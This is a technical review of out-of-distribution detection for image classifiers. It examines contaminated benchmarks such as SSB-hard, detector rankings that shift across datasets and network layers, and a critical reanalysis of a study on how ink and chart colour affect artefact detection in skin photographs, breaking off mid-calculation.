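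To find such cases in existing benchmarks, they train a linear classifier, or probe, on the fixed network's features to separate ID from OOD images, using half of the OOD set and an equal number of ID images. The probe's AUROC measures how much of the difference between the two sets is present in the features. A low value suggests that the OOD set may be impossible to detect. A high value, together with high scores for ordinary detectors, suggests that the set is too easy to help much in comparing detectors.

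The table compares their results for ImageNet with the shares of familiar images from *In or Out?*. The last column gives the highest AUROC among ten detectors. The range for Textures covers two versions of the set, with and without four classes that clearly overlap with ImageNet.

| OOD set | Images with ID objects | Probe | Best detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 2.5% | 99.8% | 97.9% |
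| Textures | 20–26% | 99.3% | 97.5% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% | 97.1% | 93.8% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% | 96.8% | 77.2% |
| NINCO | removed by hand | 93.6% | 85.2% |
| ImageNet-V2 | all, by design | 66.5% | 58.9% |

ImageNet-V2 contains newer photographs of the same thousand classes as ImageNet, so a detector should do badly at telling the two apart. By contrast, iNaturalist and Textures are nearly solved, and including them in an average raises the scores of both strong and weak detectors.

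SSB-hard is harder to interpret. It consists of 980 classes from the larger collection that ImageNet belongs to. The probe separates it well, but the best detector reaches an AUROC of only 77.2%. Long and colleagues conclude that current detectors fail to use an existing difference, which would make SSB-hard a good target for research. But 41.6% of its images contain ID objects, which suggests another explanation for the low score. If a perfect detector treated these as ordinary ID images, its AUROC would be 58.4% + 0.416 × 50%, or about 79%, hardly above the best score so far.

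Detectors can exceed this limit. On Textures, the same calculation gives a maximum of about 90%, but the best detector gets 97.5%, so it must be flagging many pictures that contain ID objects. A close-up of zebra stripes, for example, may differ from the classifier's training images even though "zebra" is one of its classes. The images of ID objects in SSB-hard are probably more like ordinary ImageNet photographs, since they come from the same collection, but only a test on a cleaned version can show how much of the gap they explain.

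A high probe score also does not prove that the images show new classes. The probe learns from labelled examples, so it can use anything that distinguishes one dataset from another, including the camera or the file format. In Balachandran's audit, a linear probe separated STL-10 from CIFAR-10 perfectly, even though the two datasets share nine classes.

### Practices that inflate scores

Zhang and colleagues name three common problems in evaluating OOD detectors: confusing terms, inconsistent datasets and faulty practices. They charted the test sets in more than 100 conference papers and found no consistent choice of ID and OOD data. This inconsistency makes results hard to compare and lets researchers pick OOD sets on which their own detector does well, though it does not shift scores in any particular direction.

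Some OOD test sets are easy because of how the images were prepared. Zhang and colleagues exclude the resized versions of Tiny ImageNet and of the scenery collection LSUN, saying that obvious artefacts in these images make detection trivial, a finding they credit to Tack and colleagues (2020). A detector can score well on such images by responding to the artefacts rather than to the new content. Not every detector benefits equally, however. The detector of Liang and colleagues, for example, did worse on resized Tiny ImageNet than on cropped patches.

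Tuning a detector on the test's own OOD images also inflates its score, so OpenOOD v1.5 reserves separate OOD images for tuning. It uses 1,000 Tiny ImageNet images from 20 held-out classes for the CIFAR classifiers, and 1,763 images from OpenImage-O for ImageNet. The rest of OpenImage-O remains in the test, so the chosen settings may still suit images from that source better than others.

A similar problem affects detectors that train on OOD images. In the first version of OpenOOD, some of the classes in these training images also appeared in the test, so the detector could learn to recognise them beforehand. For version 1.5, Zhang and colleagues started with the 800 ImageNet classes not in Tiny ImageNet and removed 203 related to CIFAR. They also trained each classifier three times instead of once, except on the full ImageNet.

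Separating the classes did not entirely remove the advantage. One method, outlier exposure, trains the classifier to be unsure about example OOD images. With CIFAR-100 as ID, it got 88.3% on near-OOD images, compared with 80.3% for maximum softmax probability. Zhang and colleagues attribute this lead to the similarity between its example OOD images and Tiny ImageNet, which is half of the near-OOD group. On far-OOD images, which look less like the examples, the lead was only about 4 points. A detector trained on photographs with purple ink would have the same kind of advantage in a test with purple ink, and its score would be a poor measure of how well it detects green ink.

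Version 1.5 still includes a contaminated set, SSB-hard, in which about four in ten images contain an object from an ImageNet class. NINCO and SSB-hard make up the near-OOD group for ImageNet with equal weight, so half of the near-OOD score comes from SSB-hard.

### Images that nobody collected

Removing bad images from a test set does not add the ones it lacks. *In or Out?* partly addresses this with synthetic test sets called unit tests. Some consist of entirely black, white or grey images, which a camera might produce if it fails or something covers the lens. A person would easily reject these images, but many detectors accept them as normal.

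The table below shows how much the choice of colour matters for a ConvNeXt, a modern image network, pretrained on the larger ImageNet collection. It includes ViM, a detector that combines penultimate-layer features with the logits, for comparison. Each figure is the share of OOD images that a detector missed when it accepted 95% of ID images.

| Detector | Single-colour images | Black | White | Grey |
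|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Mahalanobis score | 2.8% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ViM | 0.5% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A designer who tested only the general set of single-colour images would conclude that all three detectors handle plain images well. The weakness also depends on the network. With a vision transformer trained on the same larger collection, the Mahalanobis score detected every black, white and grey image, while ViM detected the black ones but missed all the white ones and 46% of the grey ones. Both detectors failed several of the 17 unit tests on at least 21 of the 26 networks, though they were often among the better detectors on photographs of real objects.

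An all-black image is very different from a black pen mark on skin, so these results cannot explain why Anthony and colleagues found black ink hard to detect. The results do show a weakness that checking the labels of existing photographs would have missed.

Inspecting the skin photographs has the same limit. An audit could confirm that all the inked images contain ink and that none of the clean ones do. But Anthony and colleagues list no blue ink, so a hospital that uses blue pens could not learn from inspecting their photographs how well the detector would work there.

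## Comparisons across datasets and detector settings

A clean test set gives a fair score only for the kind of images it contains. To find out whether good scores carry over, researchers have run the same detectors on many datasets. They found that the ranking of the detectors changes from one dataset to the next, and also with a detector's settings, such as the network layer it uses.

### Sixteen pairs of datasets

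In *No True State-of-the-Art?*, Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021) compared detectors on 16 pairs of datasets, each with one ID and one OOD dataset. The classifiers were trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or SVHN (images of house numbers). The OOD images came from another of these three datasets or from one of four others, such as a set of celebrity faces.

Tajwar and colleagues tested maximum softmax probability, the Mahalanobis score at the penultimate layer, and ODIN, the detector of Liang and colleagues. ODIN also uses the maximum softmax probability, but it first divides the logits by a constant, the temperature, and changes every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the classifier's confidence. This change is meant to raise confidence more for ID images than for OOD images. In the main comparison, they fixed all settings without looking at OOD images. The table shows on how many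 of the 16 pairs one detector had a higher AUROC than another.

| Comparison | All training images | One tenth of them |
|---|---|---|
| ODIN beats maximum softmax probability | 14 | 13 |
| Mahalanobis beats maximum softmax probability | 14 | 7 |
| Mahalanobis beats ODIN | 12 | 3 |

No detector won on all 16 pairs, which is the basis for the paper's title. Requiring a win on every pair is a strict standard, since 14 wins out of 16 is still a clear tendency. The win totals also don't reflect margins, so a lead of 0.1 points counts as much as a lead of 20. Six of the pairs use the resized versions of Tiny ImageNet and LSUN that Zhang and colleagues exclude as too easy.

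The effect of training set size is harder to dismiss. The Mahalanobis score beat ODIN on most pairs with the full training sets but lost on most with a tenth of the images. Tajwar and colleagues attribute this to the covariance matrix, which takes many images to estimate. With 100 features, it has 5,050 separate entries. Their own simpler distance-based detector, which needs no covariance matrix, beat the Mahalanobis score on 10 of the 16 pairs with the small training sets. When both ODIN and the Mahalanobis score could use OOD images to choose their settings, the ranking still switched, with Mahalanobis winning on 11 pairs with the full training sets and 6 with the small ones. A hospital with few images of its own therefore cannot rely on a ranking from a large benchmark.

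Two artificial datasets show why neither kind of detector can always outperform the other. Each point has two features, and a straight line separates the two ID classes perfectly. One detector uses the maximum softmax probability of a linear classifier, and the other uses the distance to the nearest training point.

In the first dataset, the OOD points lie far from the line and far from all training points. The distance detector gets an AUROC of 100% and maximum softmax probability gets 0%. With two classes, the maximum softmax probability is

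$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\Delta}}$$

where $\Delta$ is the gap between the two logits, which grows with distance from the line. For example, an ID point with a gap of 2 has a confidence of 88%, while an OOD point five times as far from the line has a gap of 10 and a confidence of 99.995%. The detector therefore rates the OOD point as more normal.

In the second dataset, the OOD points lie close to the line, where confidence is low, so maximum softmax probability has an AUROC of 100%. The ID classes are spread out, so many ID test points are some way from their nearest training point, while a few stray training points lie right beside the OOD group. The distance detector therefore often rates OOD points as more normal than ID test points, and its AUROC is 32.5%.

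### From ordinary photographs to medical images

Berger, Paschali and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence-based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested how well detector rankings carry over to medical images. They first used a CIFAR-10 classifier with SVHN as the OOD set, and then two chest X-ray classifiers. One distinguished enlarged hearts from collapsed lungs, and its OOD set contained X-rays showing fractures. The other distinguished cloudy areas in the lung from fluid around it, and its OOD set contained X-rays showing fractures or pneumonia. The deep ensemble in the table averages the predictions of several separately trained networks.

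| Detector | House numbers | Fractures | Fractures or pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 93.9% | 67.8% | 45.8% |
| Deep ensemble | 96.0% | 70.4% | 44.5% |
| ODIN | 96.4% | 84.1% | 86.2% |
| Mahalanobis score | 98.4% | 58.0% | 52.6% |

The Mahalanobis score was the best of these four on house numbers and the worst on fractures. Berger and colleagues first suspected that the poor fracture result came from the size of the hidden layer, which had 401,408 values for the X-rays and 40,960 for CIFAR-10. But shrinking the layer lowered the AUROC from 60.2% to at most 56.3%. They then plotted the features in two dimensions. The X-ray classes overlapped with each other and with the fractures, while the CIFAR-10 classes formed separate clusters. The overlap fits the poor result, since the Mahalanobis score assumes one compact cloud per class, but a plot alone does not establish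 the cause.

ODIN's lead on the X-rays came from the pixel changes. With temperature scaling alone, its AUROC on fractures was 67.8%, the same as for maximum softmax probability, and with the pixel changes alone it was 84.1%. Tajwar and colleagues set the pixel change to zero in their main comparison, so the two studies tested rather different detectors under the name ODIN.

ODIN looks much less dependable in a larger comparison. In *OpenMIBOOD*, Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025) ran 24 detectors on three medical benchmarks built from 14 datasets, each benchmark with one classifier and three levels of distribution shift.

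| Classifier's task | Covariate-shifted | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find dividing cells in tumour tissue | Other scanners | Other tumours, some from dogs | Cervical and breast cells with other stains |
| Name the instrument in gallbladder surgery | Smoke | Other instruments and operations | Bowel polyps, eye surgery |
| Recognise Alzheimer's disease in brain MRI | Another scanner or MRI type | Strokes, tumours, CT scans | Heart and abdomen |

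Unlike Zhang and colleagues, Gutbrod and colleagues measure how well detectors separate covariate-shifted images from the training data, because a medical classifier may perform poorly on images from another scanner. They also class the CT scans as near-OOD because CT reveals different signs of disease from the technique used for the training images, even though the scans show the same patients with the same diagnoses.

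The next table gives the AUROC of four of the detectors. ViM, which combines features and logits, had the second-highest average on near-OOD images.

| Detector | Cells, near | Cells, far | Surgery, near | Surgery, far | Brain, near | Brain, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 55.9% | 80.9% | 50.2% | 32.5% | 53.5% | 78.5% |
| ODIN | 61.4% | 85.1% | 41.8% | 71.8% | 59.5% | 58.6% |
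| Mahalanobis score | 63.2% | 90.9% | 76.5% | 51.5% | 96.2% | 100% |
| ViM | 62.7% | 84.8% | 81.1% | 55.3% | 98.4% | 100% |

In surgery, ODIN did far better on far-OOD images than on near-OOD ones, while the other three detectors did worse on the far-OOD images. The Mahalanobis score was close to chance on pictures of bowel polyps and eye operations, which look obviously different from gallbladder surgery to a person. ViM averaged 80.7% on near-OOD images, but its results ranged from 62.7% on cells to 98.4% on brain scans.

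Detectors ranked differently on ordinary photographs and medical images. Those that use probabilities or logits tended to do better on ImageNet, while those that use features tended to do better on the medical images. Gutbrod and colleagues suggest that this is because medical images vary less and have fewer classes, so the ID features form tighter groups. As evidence, they report that pixel brightness varies about a third less in their tissue and surgery images than in ImageNet, but they did not test whether this lower variation causes the difference in rankings. ViM came closest to doing well on both kinds of image.

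Knowing that a dataset contains medical images is not enough to predict how detectors will rank on it. The Mahalanobis score did well on brain scans and badly on the chest X-rays of Berger and colleagues, while ODIN did the reverse. This may be because the X-rays with fractures came from the same collection as the training images, whereas many of the OOD sets in *OpenMIBOOD* came from other scanners or hospitals.

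Results for the top detector in *OpenMIBOOD* support this explanation. The detector combines Mahalanobis scores from many layers, using weights learned from example OOD images. Its average on near-OOD images was 96.1%. It separated a set of tumours almost perfectly when the species, tumour type, scanner and laboratory all differed from the training data, but did much worse on another human tumour from the same scanner and laboratory as the training data. Gutbrod and colleagues conclude that it relies heavily on differences in how the images look, and they warn that its average may be misleading.

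The surgery benchmark also contains a real case similar to the first artificial dataset of Tajwar and colleagues. When the classifier labelled an instrument as a grasper, its mean confidence was 79% on ID images and 94% on OOD images of robotic instruments. The detectors that use only probabilities or logits averaged an AUROC of 33.7% on this OOD set, well below chance.

Moderate smoke was also hard to detect. Gutbrod and colleagues point out that it often covered parts of the image without instruments, and suggest that an instrument classifier barely represents those parts. If so, the same smoke might be easier to detect with an organ classifier, though they did not train one to check. Their idea is close to that of Anthony and colleagues, since in both, detection depends on how the artefact relates to the ROI.

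### Detectors built on vision-language models

Newer detectors use vision-language models such as CLIP, which learn from images paired with text. These detectors compare an image with a phrase for each ID class, such as "a photo of a dalmatian", and flag the image if no phrase fits well. Some also compare it with phrases for things outside the ID classes.

Noda, Miyai and colleagues (2025) tested nine such detectors in *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models*. On the usual, easy OOD sets for ImageNet, all nine scored between 90% and 95%, which makes them hard to tell apart. For a harder test, they split ImageNet's own classes into 500 ID and 500 OOD classes, with close relatives on opposite sides. For example, dalmatians were ID and Great Pyrenees dogs were OOD. They also tested the detectors on photographs from automatic wildlife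 cameras and on satellite images.

Of the nine detectors, NegPrompt scored highest on the split ImageNet classes (81.0%) and lowest on the wildlife photographs (57.6%). NegLabel came first on the wildlife photographs (78.7%) and on the easy sets, but eighth on the split classes. On the satellite images, every detector scored between 51% and 57%. Training on a few in-distribution examples made the classifier more accurate on wildlife, but the best detectors there used no such training.

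The ranking barely changed when Noda and colleagues added newer photographs, corrupted copies, and drawings and other renditions to both the ID and the OOD side, while keeping the original photographs and the split of ImageNet classes. All nine scores fell, but the rank correlation between the old and new scores was 0.90. In this comparison, changing the style affected the ranking less than changing the classes and dataset.

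Another setting is the wording of the text prompts used by detectors based on vision-language models (VLMs). In *An Empirical Analysis of VLM-based OOD Detection*, Lee, Cao and colleagues (2025) found that these detectors cope well with common image noise but are highly sensitive to prompt wording.

These results do not show whether such detectors find red ink more easily than black. Noda and colleagues report scores by dataset, not by artefact type or colour, and none of the 24 detectors in *OpenMIBOOD* is built on a vision-language model. Anthony and colleagues left out vision-language detectors because the models' huge training sets probably contain the public skin photographs or similar artefacts. This makes sense for a study of causes, but it means their findings on colour may not apply to these detectors.

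### Squares, rings and the choice of layer

Changing the layer can matter as much as changing the detector. In *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks*, Anthony and Kamnitsas (2023) trained a classifier to tell enlarged hearts from collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. They added a grey square covering 5%, 7.5% or 10% of the image at a random position on held-out X-rays, and computed the Mahalanobis score after every operation in the network.

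Larger squares were easier to detect, and the score detected squares better when computed from early layers than from late ones. It did poorly at the last hidden layer, which researchers often use for this score. The AUROC differed even between neighbouring operations, and it usually rose after a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. When Anthony and Kamnitsas used a white ring instead of a square, the AUROC peaked at a different depth.

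An obvious remedy is to add up the scores from several layers. If $D_\ell(x)$ is the Mahalanobis score of image $x$ at layer $\ell$, the combined score is

$$D(x) = \sum_\ell \alpha_\ell D_\ell(x)$$

and the weights $\alpha_\ell$ come from examples of OOD images. But the weights that worked best for squares made rings harder to detect, and vice versa.

A simplified example shows why. Suppose there are two layers, and the scores of clean images at each are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A square raises the score at the early layer by 2 and has no effect at the late layer, and a ring does the opposite. Putting all the weight on the early layer gives an AUROC of 92% for squares and 50% for rings. Equal weights give 84% for both, because the layer that does not respond to the artefact still adds random variation. Shifting weight towards either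 layer improves detection of one shape and worsens detection of the other.

Giving each layer its own threshold can catch more artefacts than summing the two layers' scores. When the two thresholds together raise false alarms on 5% of clean images, they catch 53% of squares and 53% of rings. The equally weighted sum catches only 41% at the same rate of false alarms. If the designer knew which shape would appear, the better layer for that shape would catch 64% on its own.

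Anthony and Kamnitsas found similar patterns with real differences between X-rays. They trained classifiers to recognise fluid around the lungs on X-rays that showed no medical devices. The OOD images showed pacemakers in one test and were of women in the other, where the classifier had learned only from men. The table gives the AUROC with a ResNet18, a common image network.

| Detector | Pacemakers | Women |
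|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 58.4% | 57.0% |
| Mahalanobis, last hidden layer | 57.1% | 55.6% |
| Mahalanobis, layers weighted equally | 64.5% | 64.3% |
| The same without the last hidden layer | 71.4% | 70.3% |
| Mahalanobis, best single layer | 75.1% | 72.2% |

The Mahalanobis score looks slightly worse than maximum softmax probability with the last hidden layer, but it is 15 to 17 points better with the best layer. Berger and colleagues used the last hidden layer when they found that the Mahalanobis score performed poorly on chest X-rays, so a different layer might have changed their ranking.

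The best layer came after the 51st operation for pacemakers and after the 44th for women. Finding the best layer requires OOD images of the right kind, so Anthony and Kamnitsas treat these figures as an upper limit. They also tried four separate detectors at different depths and flagged an image if any of them classed it as OOD. Across both tasks, the average of the share of ID images accepted and the share of OOD images flagged was 71.4%, compared with 68.1% for the best weighted sum. They chose the four thresholds using the same two OOD tasks, so the 71.4% is also an upper limit.

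### The best layer for each ink colour

The choice of layer also affects whether a colour difference appears. Anthony and colleagues computed the Mahalanobis score at layers throughout a ResNet18 for skin photographs with red, purple and black ink. Red ink had the highest AUROC at most layers, but at some it was no easier to detect than the other two, so a test using only one of those layers would not have shown the Invisible Gorilla Effect.

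Agreement among most of the layers is weaker evidence than it looks, because every layer scored the same 22 photographs marked with red ink. If a few of these happen to have unusually large or dark marks, red ink will look easy to detect at many layers.

Anthony and colleagues' main results use the best layer for each group of artefacts, so the scores for red ink and other ink may come from different layers. A hospital has to fix one layer in advance, and that layer may not reach both scores. How choosing separately affects the gap between the scores depends on the fixed layer used for comparison. The AUROCs below are invented.

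| Choice of layer | Red ink | Other ink | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer A for both | 80% | 60% | 20 points |
| Layer B for both | 70% | 65% | 5 points |
| Best layer for each | 80% | 65% | 15 points |

Whatever the scores, moving a colour away from its own best layer cannot raise its AUROC. Using layer A, the best for red ink, for both colours therefore gives a gap at least as large as tuning each colour separately, while using layer B, the best for other ink, gives a gap no larger. A hospital that tuned its detector on all the inked photographs together would choose layer B, since fewer than 1% of them contain red ink, so separate tuning exaggerates the gap for that hospital.

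Chance shifts the results in the same direction. The highest of many noisy scores is usually too high, and more noise makes the error larger. Scores from fewer images are noisier, so choosing the best of 66 layers probably inflates the score for the 22 red images more than the score for the 2,342 others. The inflation is limited, however, because all layers score the same photographs, which makes their errors correlated.

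Anthony and colleagues also ran a test that avoids separate tuning. They chose the layer that did best on all inked photographs together and used it to compare red ink with green. Red ink was still easier to detect, and the difference was too consistent across 25 trained networks to be due to chance in training. Photographs with purple or black ink made up 98% of those used to choose the layer, so the choice did not favour red. Separate tuning therefore cannot explain the whole difference between red and green, though there were only 22 photographs of each.

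Separate tuning also affects comparisons between detectors, because a detector with more settings to choose from is more likely to have one that suits a particular artefact. With the ResNet18, Anthony and colleagues tried 330 settings for a nearest-neighbour detector, 66 for the Mahalanobis score and only one for maximum softmax probability.

### Too many differences at once

All these comparisons support the conclusion that an AUROC applies to one detector with particular settings on a particular set of OOD images, and that changing any of the three can reverse a ranking. The comparisons are much less useful for explaining why rankings change, because datasets differ in many ways at once.

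When Berger and colleagues moved from CIFAR-10 to chest X-rays, for example, they changed the subject, the image size, the number of classes and the kind of OOD image. They also replaced a 28-layer network with a narrower 100-layer one. Any of these changes could have made the Mahalanobis score perform worse. The two tumour sets that gave very different results in *OpenMIBOOD* differ in species, tumour type, scanner and laboratory, so we cannot tell how much each difference contributed. Adding more datasets does not solve this if the same properties still change together.

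Comparing the square with the ring is closer to a controlled test, because Anthony and Kamnitsas added both to the same X-rays and used the same classifier. But the square was grey and the ring was white, so either shape or brightness could have changed which layer was best. Separating their effects would also require a white square and a grey ring.

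## Natural artefacts sorted by colour

Anthony and colleagues sorted photographs from one collection by the colour of the ink or colour chart in them, which avoids many of the differences that make whole datasets hard to compare. The classifier, its task and the clean test images stay the same for every colour, so a difference in detection between red and black ink can't come from a change of network or body part. But the photographs with red ink show different lesions from those with black ink, and may come from different clinics, so colour may not be the only cause.

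### Four comparisons

The study includes four sets of natural artefacts. The numbers in brackets are image counts.

| Images | Artefact | Clean images (training / test) | Similar colours | Dissimilar colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin | Ink | 25,266 / 6,316 | red (22) | purple (1,481), black (839), green (22) |
| Skin | Small colour charts | 25,266 / 6,316 | yellow (419), red (321), orange (207) | blue (904), green (185), white or grey (92), black (5) |
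| Pills | Ink | 233 / 58 | red (12) | yellow (6) |
| Metal nuts | Ink | 286 / 71 | black (8) | blue (8) |

Anthony and colleagues labelled 11,355 images by colour but left out images with artefacts of several colours and those with large charts. The four comparisons use about 4,500 images.

They repeated the tests with three networks: ResNet18, VGG16 and a vision transformer. They trained each network 25 times, in five rounds of cross-validation, with each fifth of the clean images serving as the test set once per round. Training did not include random colour changes, which would have altered the lesions' colour. The study reports 3,795 detector settings in all, which matches the total for the vision transformer, the network with the most layers to choose from. ResNet18, which produced the main results, has about 2,000.

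The name "Invisible Gorilla Effect" comes from a psychology experiment in which people counted passes between basketball players in white shirts. About half of them failed to notice a person in a gorilla suit walking through the scene (Hults, 2024). Later research found that people notice unexpected objects more often when the objects resemble what they are watching, and Anthony and colleagues saw a parallel in how detectors respond to artefacts.

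### Measuring colour similarity

A digital image stores each colour as three numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue. Anthony and colleagues measure similarity as the straight-line distance between the mean colour of an artefact and the mean colour of the ROI:

$$d = \sqrt{(R_a - R_r)^2 + (G_a - G_r)^2 + (B_a - B_r)^2}$$

The subscript $a$ stands for the artefact and $r$ for the ROI. Lesions have a mean colour of (176, 116, 77), based on a sample of 100 images. Red charts have a mean of (222, 52, 57), so their distance from the lesion colour is √(46² + 64² + 20²) = 81.3. White charts have a mean of (144, 158, 162) and a distance of √(32² + 42² + 85²) = 100.1. The threshold is 90, so red charts are classed as similar to lesions and white charts as dissimilar.

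The other distances are 43.0 for orange, 86.2 for yellow, 124.2 for black, 128.4 for green and 129.7 for blue. Any threshold between 86.2 and 100.1 would give the same two groups. A threshold of 85 would move the yellow charts, which make up 44% of the similar group, into the other group.

Some measures of colour difference match human vision better than RGB distance, but Anthony and colleagues chose RGB distance because the network receives its input in RGB. A larger problem is that they use one mean colour for all lesions, although some are much darker than others. For example, a dark brown lesion with the colour (100, 65, 50) would be 36 units from the black charts and 123 from the red ones, so black would be the similar colour for that photograph.

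Distance from the lesion colour also does not predict difficulty within the dissimilar group. Anthony and colleagues report that black was the hardest colour to detect and green the easiest of the dissimilar inks, but green charts are slightly farther from the lesion colour than black ones. If the inks roughly match the charts in colour and detection declined steadily with distance, green would be harder to detect than black.

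The published tables give no mean colours for ink on skin, so readers can't check how close red ink is to the lesions in colour. If red ink has the same colour as the red charts, it is only 9 units under the threshold. The tables also list blue charts as (65, 52, 57), which has more red than blue and shares its last two numbers with the red charts. This looks like a copying error, but it probably doesn't affect the grouping. If the first number is right, blue charts differ from the lesions by 111 in red alone, which exceeds the threshold.

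The measure also assumes that the classifier uses the lesion. To check this, Anthony and colleagues applied seven methods that highlight the pixels most important to a classifier's answer. All seven highlighted the lesion in the three photographs included in the paper, but these highlights are for a VGG16, while the main results are for a ResNet18.

### Ink and charts give different results

With the ResNet18, the AUROC is on average 7.1 points lower on dissimilar colours than on similar ones for the 17 feature-based detectors, and 1.5 points lower for the 13 confidence-based ones. Anthony and colleagues conclude that colour affects feature-based detectors more. But these figures average the results for ink and charts, and detectors behave very differently on the two. For example, the Mahalanobis score's average drop of 7.3 points combines a drop of 13.3 points on one artefact type with a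 drop of 1.3 on the other.

The next table shows the two artefacts separately for all three networks. Each entry is the mean drop in AUROC, in percentage points, calculated from the published results.

| Network | Feature-based, ink | Feature-based, charts | Confidence-based, ink | Confidence-based, charts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 12.1 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Vision transformer | 7.3 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
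| VGG16 | 15.5 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 0.4 |

With the ResNet18, the two kinds of detector lose about the same amount on charts, so the whole difference between 7.1 and 1.5 points comes from ink, where the similar group contains only 22 photographs.

The colour of charts made little difference even when the charts were hard to detect. With the VGG16, none of the feature-based detectors scores above 83% on charts, yet the average drop is even smaller than with the ResNet18. The small drop with the ResNet18 could be because charts were too easy to detect, since several feature-based detectors score above 90% on them, which leaves little room for colour to matter. But the VGG16 result differs from what Anthony and colleagues expect, which is that colour matters for artefacts that are hard to detect.

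Individual detectors vary widely. The table gives the AUROC of six of them with the ResNet18.

| Detector | Red ink | Other ink | Similar charts | Other charts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative Aware Norm | 75.6% | 48.5% | 72.5% | 68.1% |
| Nearest neighbours | 85.7% | 70.1% | 91.3% | 90.6% |
| Mahalanobis score | 77.0% | 63.6% | 96.7% | 95.4% |
| NuSA | 75.0% | 75.0% | 56.2% | 53.2% |
| Maximum softmax probability | 69.8% | 68.7% | 57.5% | 55.4% |
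| DICE | 69.0% | 71.3% | 59.1% | 57.0% |

Negative Aware Norm, which scores images by the overall size of a layer's activations, has the largest drop on ink, to slightly below chance. NuSA, which measures how much of the feature vector the last layer does not use, is also feature-based but shows no drop on ink. DICE, a confidence-based detector that removes the less important weights from the last layer, does slightly better on ink of other colours than on red ink. Anthony and colleagues give the standard deviation of the drops among feature-based detectors as 1.8 points, but the drops in their table have a standard deviation of 3.9. The average drop of 7.1 points is therefore a poor estimate of the drop for any one detector.

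The abstract reports that the Mahalanobis score does 31.5% better on red ink than on black. This is most likely a relative difference, which would put black ink at about 58.5% and the gap at 18.4 points. If the difference were 31.5 percentage points, black ink would score 45.5%, which is worse than chance and unlikely for a result that uses the best of 66 layers. The paper also usually marks percentage-point differences with "pp", and the abstract does not.

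### Detectors that do not use the classifier

Some of the largest drops occur in detectors that don't use the classifier and never learn which lesions are malignant. Deep SVDD trains a network to map clean photographs close to a central point, and scores a new image by its distance from that point. Foreign Patch Interpolation trains a network to recognise patches pasted from other images. Both lose between 10 and 14 points on dissimilar colours, averaged over ink and charts.

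Anthony and colleagues cite these drops as evidence that the effect is more than a by-product of how well the classifier generalises. The drops are also a problem for their own explanation, because a detector that does not use the classifier cannot depend on which parts of an image the classifier uses. Both detectors learned from photographs of lesions, so the effect may depend only on whether an artefact resembles the colours in the training images. On skin photographs, the colour measure cannot separate this explanation from resemblance to the ROI if the surrounding skin is also closer to red and orange than to blue and green.

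The two detectors that use a diffusion model did not follow the pattern and did slightly better on dissimilar colours on average. The one scored by mean squared error was the only detector of the 40 for which Anthony and colleagues report no drop on either ink or charts.

### How much ink harms the diagnosis

A missed artefact matters most when the classifier gets the diagnosis wrong. In their conference slides, Anthony and colleagues give the ResNet18's accuracy as 90.8% on ID photographs and 74.3% on OOD ones. They do not name the artefact there, but it is probably ink. Accuracy falls by about 20 points with purple ink and 9 with black, and the average weighted by the number of photographs is 16 points, close to the 16.5-point drop in the slides.

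These figures give a rough idea of how many errors could reach a doctor. The classifier misdiagnoses about 29% of photographs with purple ink. When its threshold lets 80% of clean photographs pass, the Mahalanobis score misses 64% of those with ink other than red. If wrong diagnoses are equally common among missed and detected photographs, about 19 of every 100 photographs with purple ink would be misdiagnosed and pass the detector, compared with about 7 of every 100 clean ones.

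Some of the lost accuracy may come from the lesions rather than the ink, for example if doctors mark suspicious lesions more often than harmless ones. Comparing the same lesion with and without ink would separate the two effects.

Anthony and colleagues also tested whether the colours that harm accuracy most are the easiest to detect. They plotted the loss of accuracy for each ink colour against the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score and found a weak correlation of 0.39. The correlation seems to rest on four averages, one per colour. With four points, a 95% interval runs from about −0.91 to 0.98, so the true relationship could be strong in either direction.

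### Ink on pills and metal nuts

Tests on manufactured objects could show that the effect extends beyond skin. With the ResNet18, feature-based detectors drop by an average of 7.9 points on pills and 9.5 points on metal nuts. Confidence-based detectors drop by 2.3 and 8.1 points, so the two kinds are close on nuts. The nearest-neighbour detector has the largest gap, scoring 71.0% on nuts with one ink colour and 36.9% on nuts with the other.

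These results are in the expected direction, but the metal nuts are a poor test of colour similarity. The two inks are 40.9 and 45.1 units from the mean colour of the nuts, on either side of the threshold of 42. On skin, the distances for charts range from 43 to 130, so even the "dissimilar" ink is nearly as close in colour to the nuts as orange charts are to lesions. A difference of 4 units is unlikely to cause a 34-point gap in AUROC. The size or position of the stains may matter more.

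It is also unclear which ink colour counts as similar. The list of mean colours labels blue as similar and black as dissimilar, but the captions of the full results reverse these labels. Anthony and colleagues repeat this contradiction in the supplement to the conference version.

The list may have swapped the names of the two inks. It gives "blue" ink as (57, 59, 59), which is almost grey, and "black" ink as (49, 53, 68), which contains more blue. If so, the captions are right and the results support the effect. If the names in the list are correct and the captions also describe the results correctly, most detectors did better on the ink that is farther from the nuts, which would count against the effect.

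For pills, the captions consistently label red as similar and yellow as dissimilar. But the published tables give no mean colour for the pills or for the ink on them.

### How precise are results from 22 photographs?

The published confidence intervals for the Mahalanobis score on skin photographs are about ±1 point, but they cover only the variation between trained classifiers. A hospital that will see new photographs with red ink needs to know how much the AUROC depends on the particular 22 red-ink photographs in the test.

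A standard formula by Hanley and McNeil estimates this sampling error. For an AUROC of $A$, with $n$ OOD images and $M$ ID images, the standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{A(1-A) + (n-1)(Q_1 - A^2) + (M-1)(Q_2 - A^2)}{nM}}$$

Here $Q_1 = A/(2-A)$ estimates the probability that two random OOD images both score higher than a random ID image, and $Q_2 = 2A^2/(1+A)$ estimates the probability that a random OOD image scores higher than two random ID images.

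For red ink, $A$ is 0.77, $n$ is 22 and $M$ is 6,316. This gives

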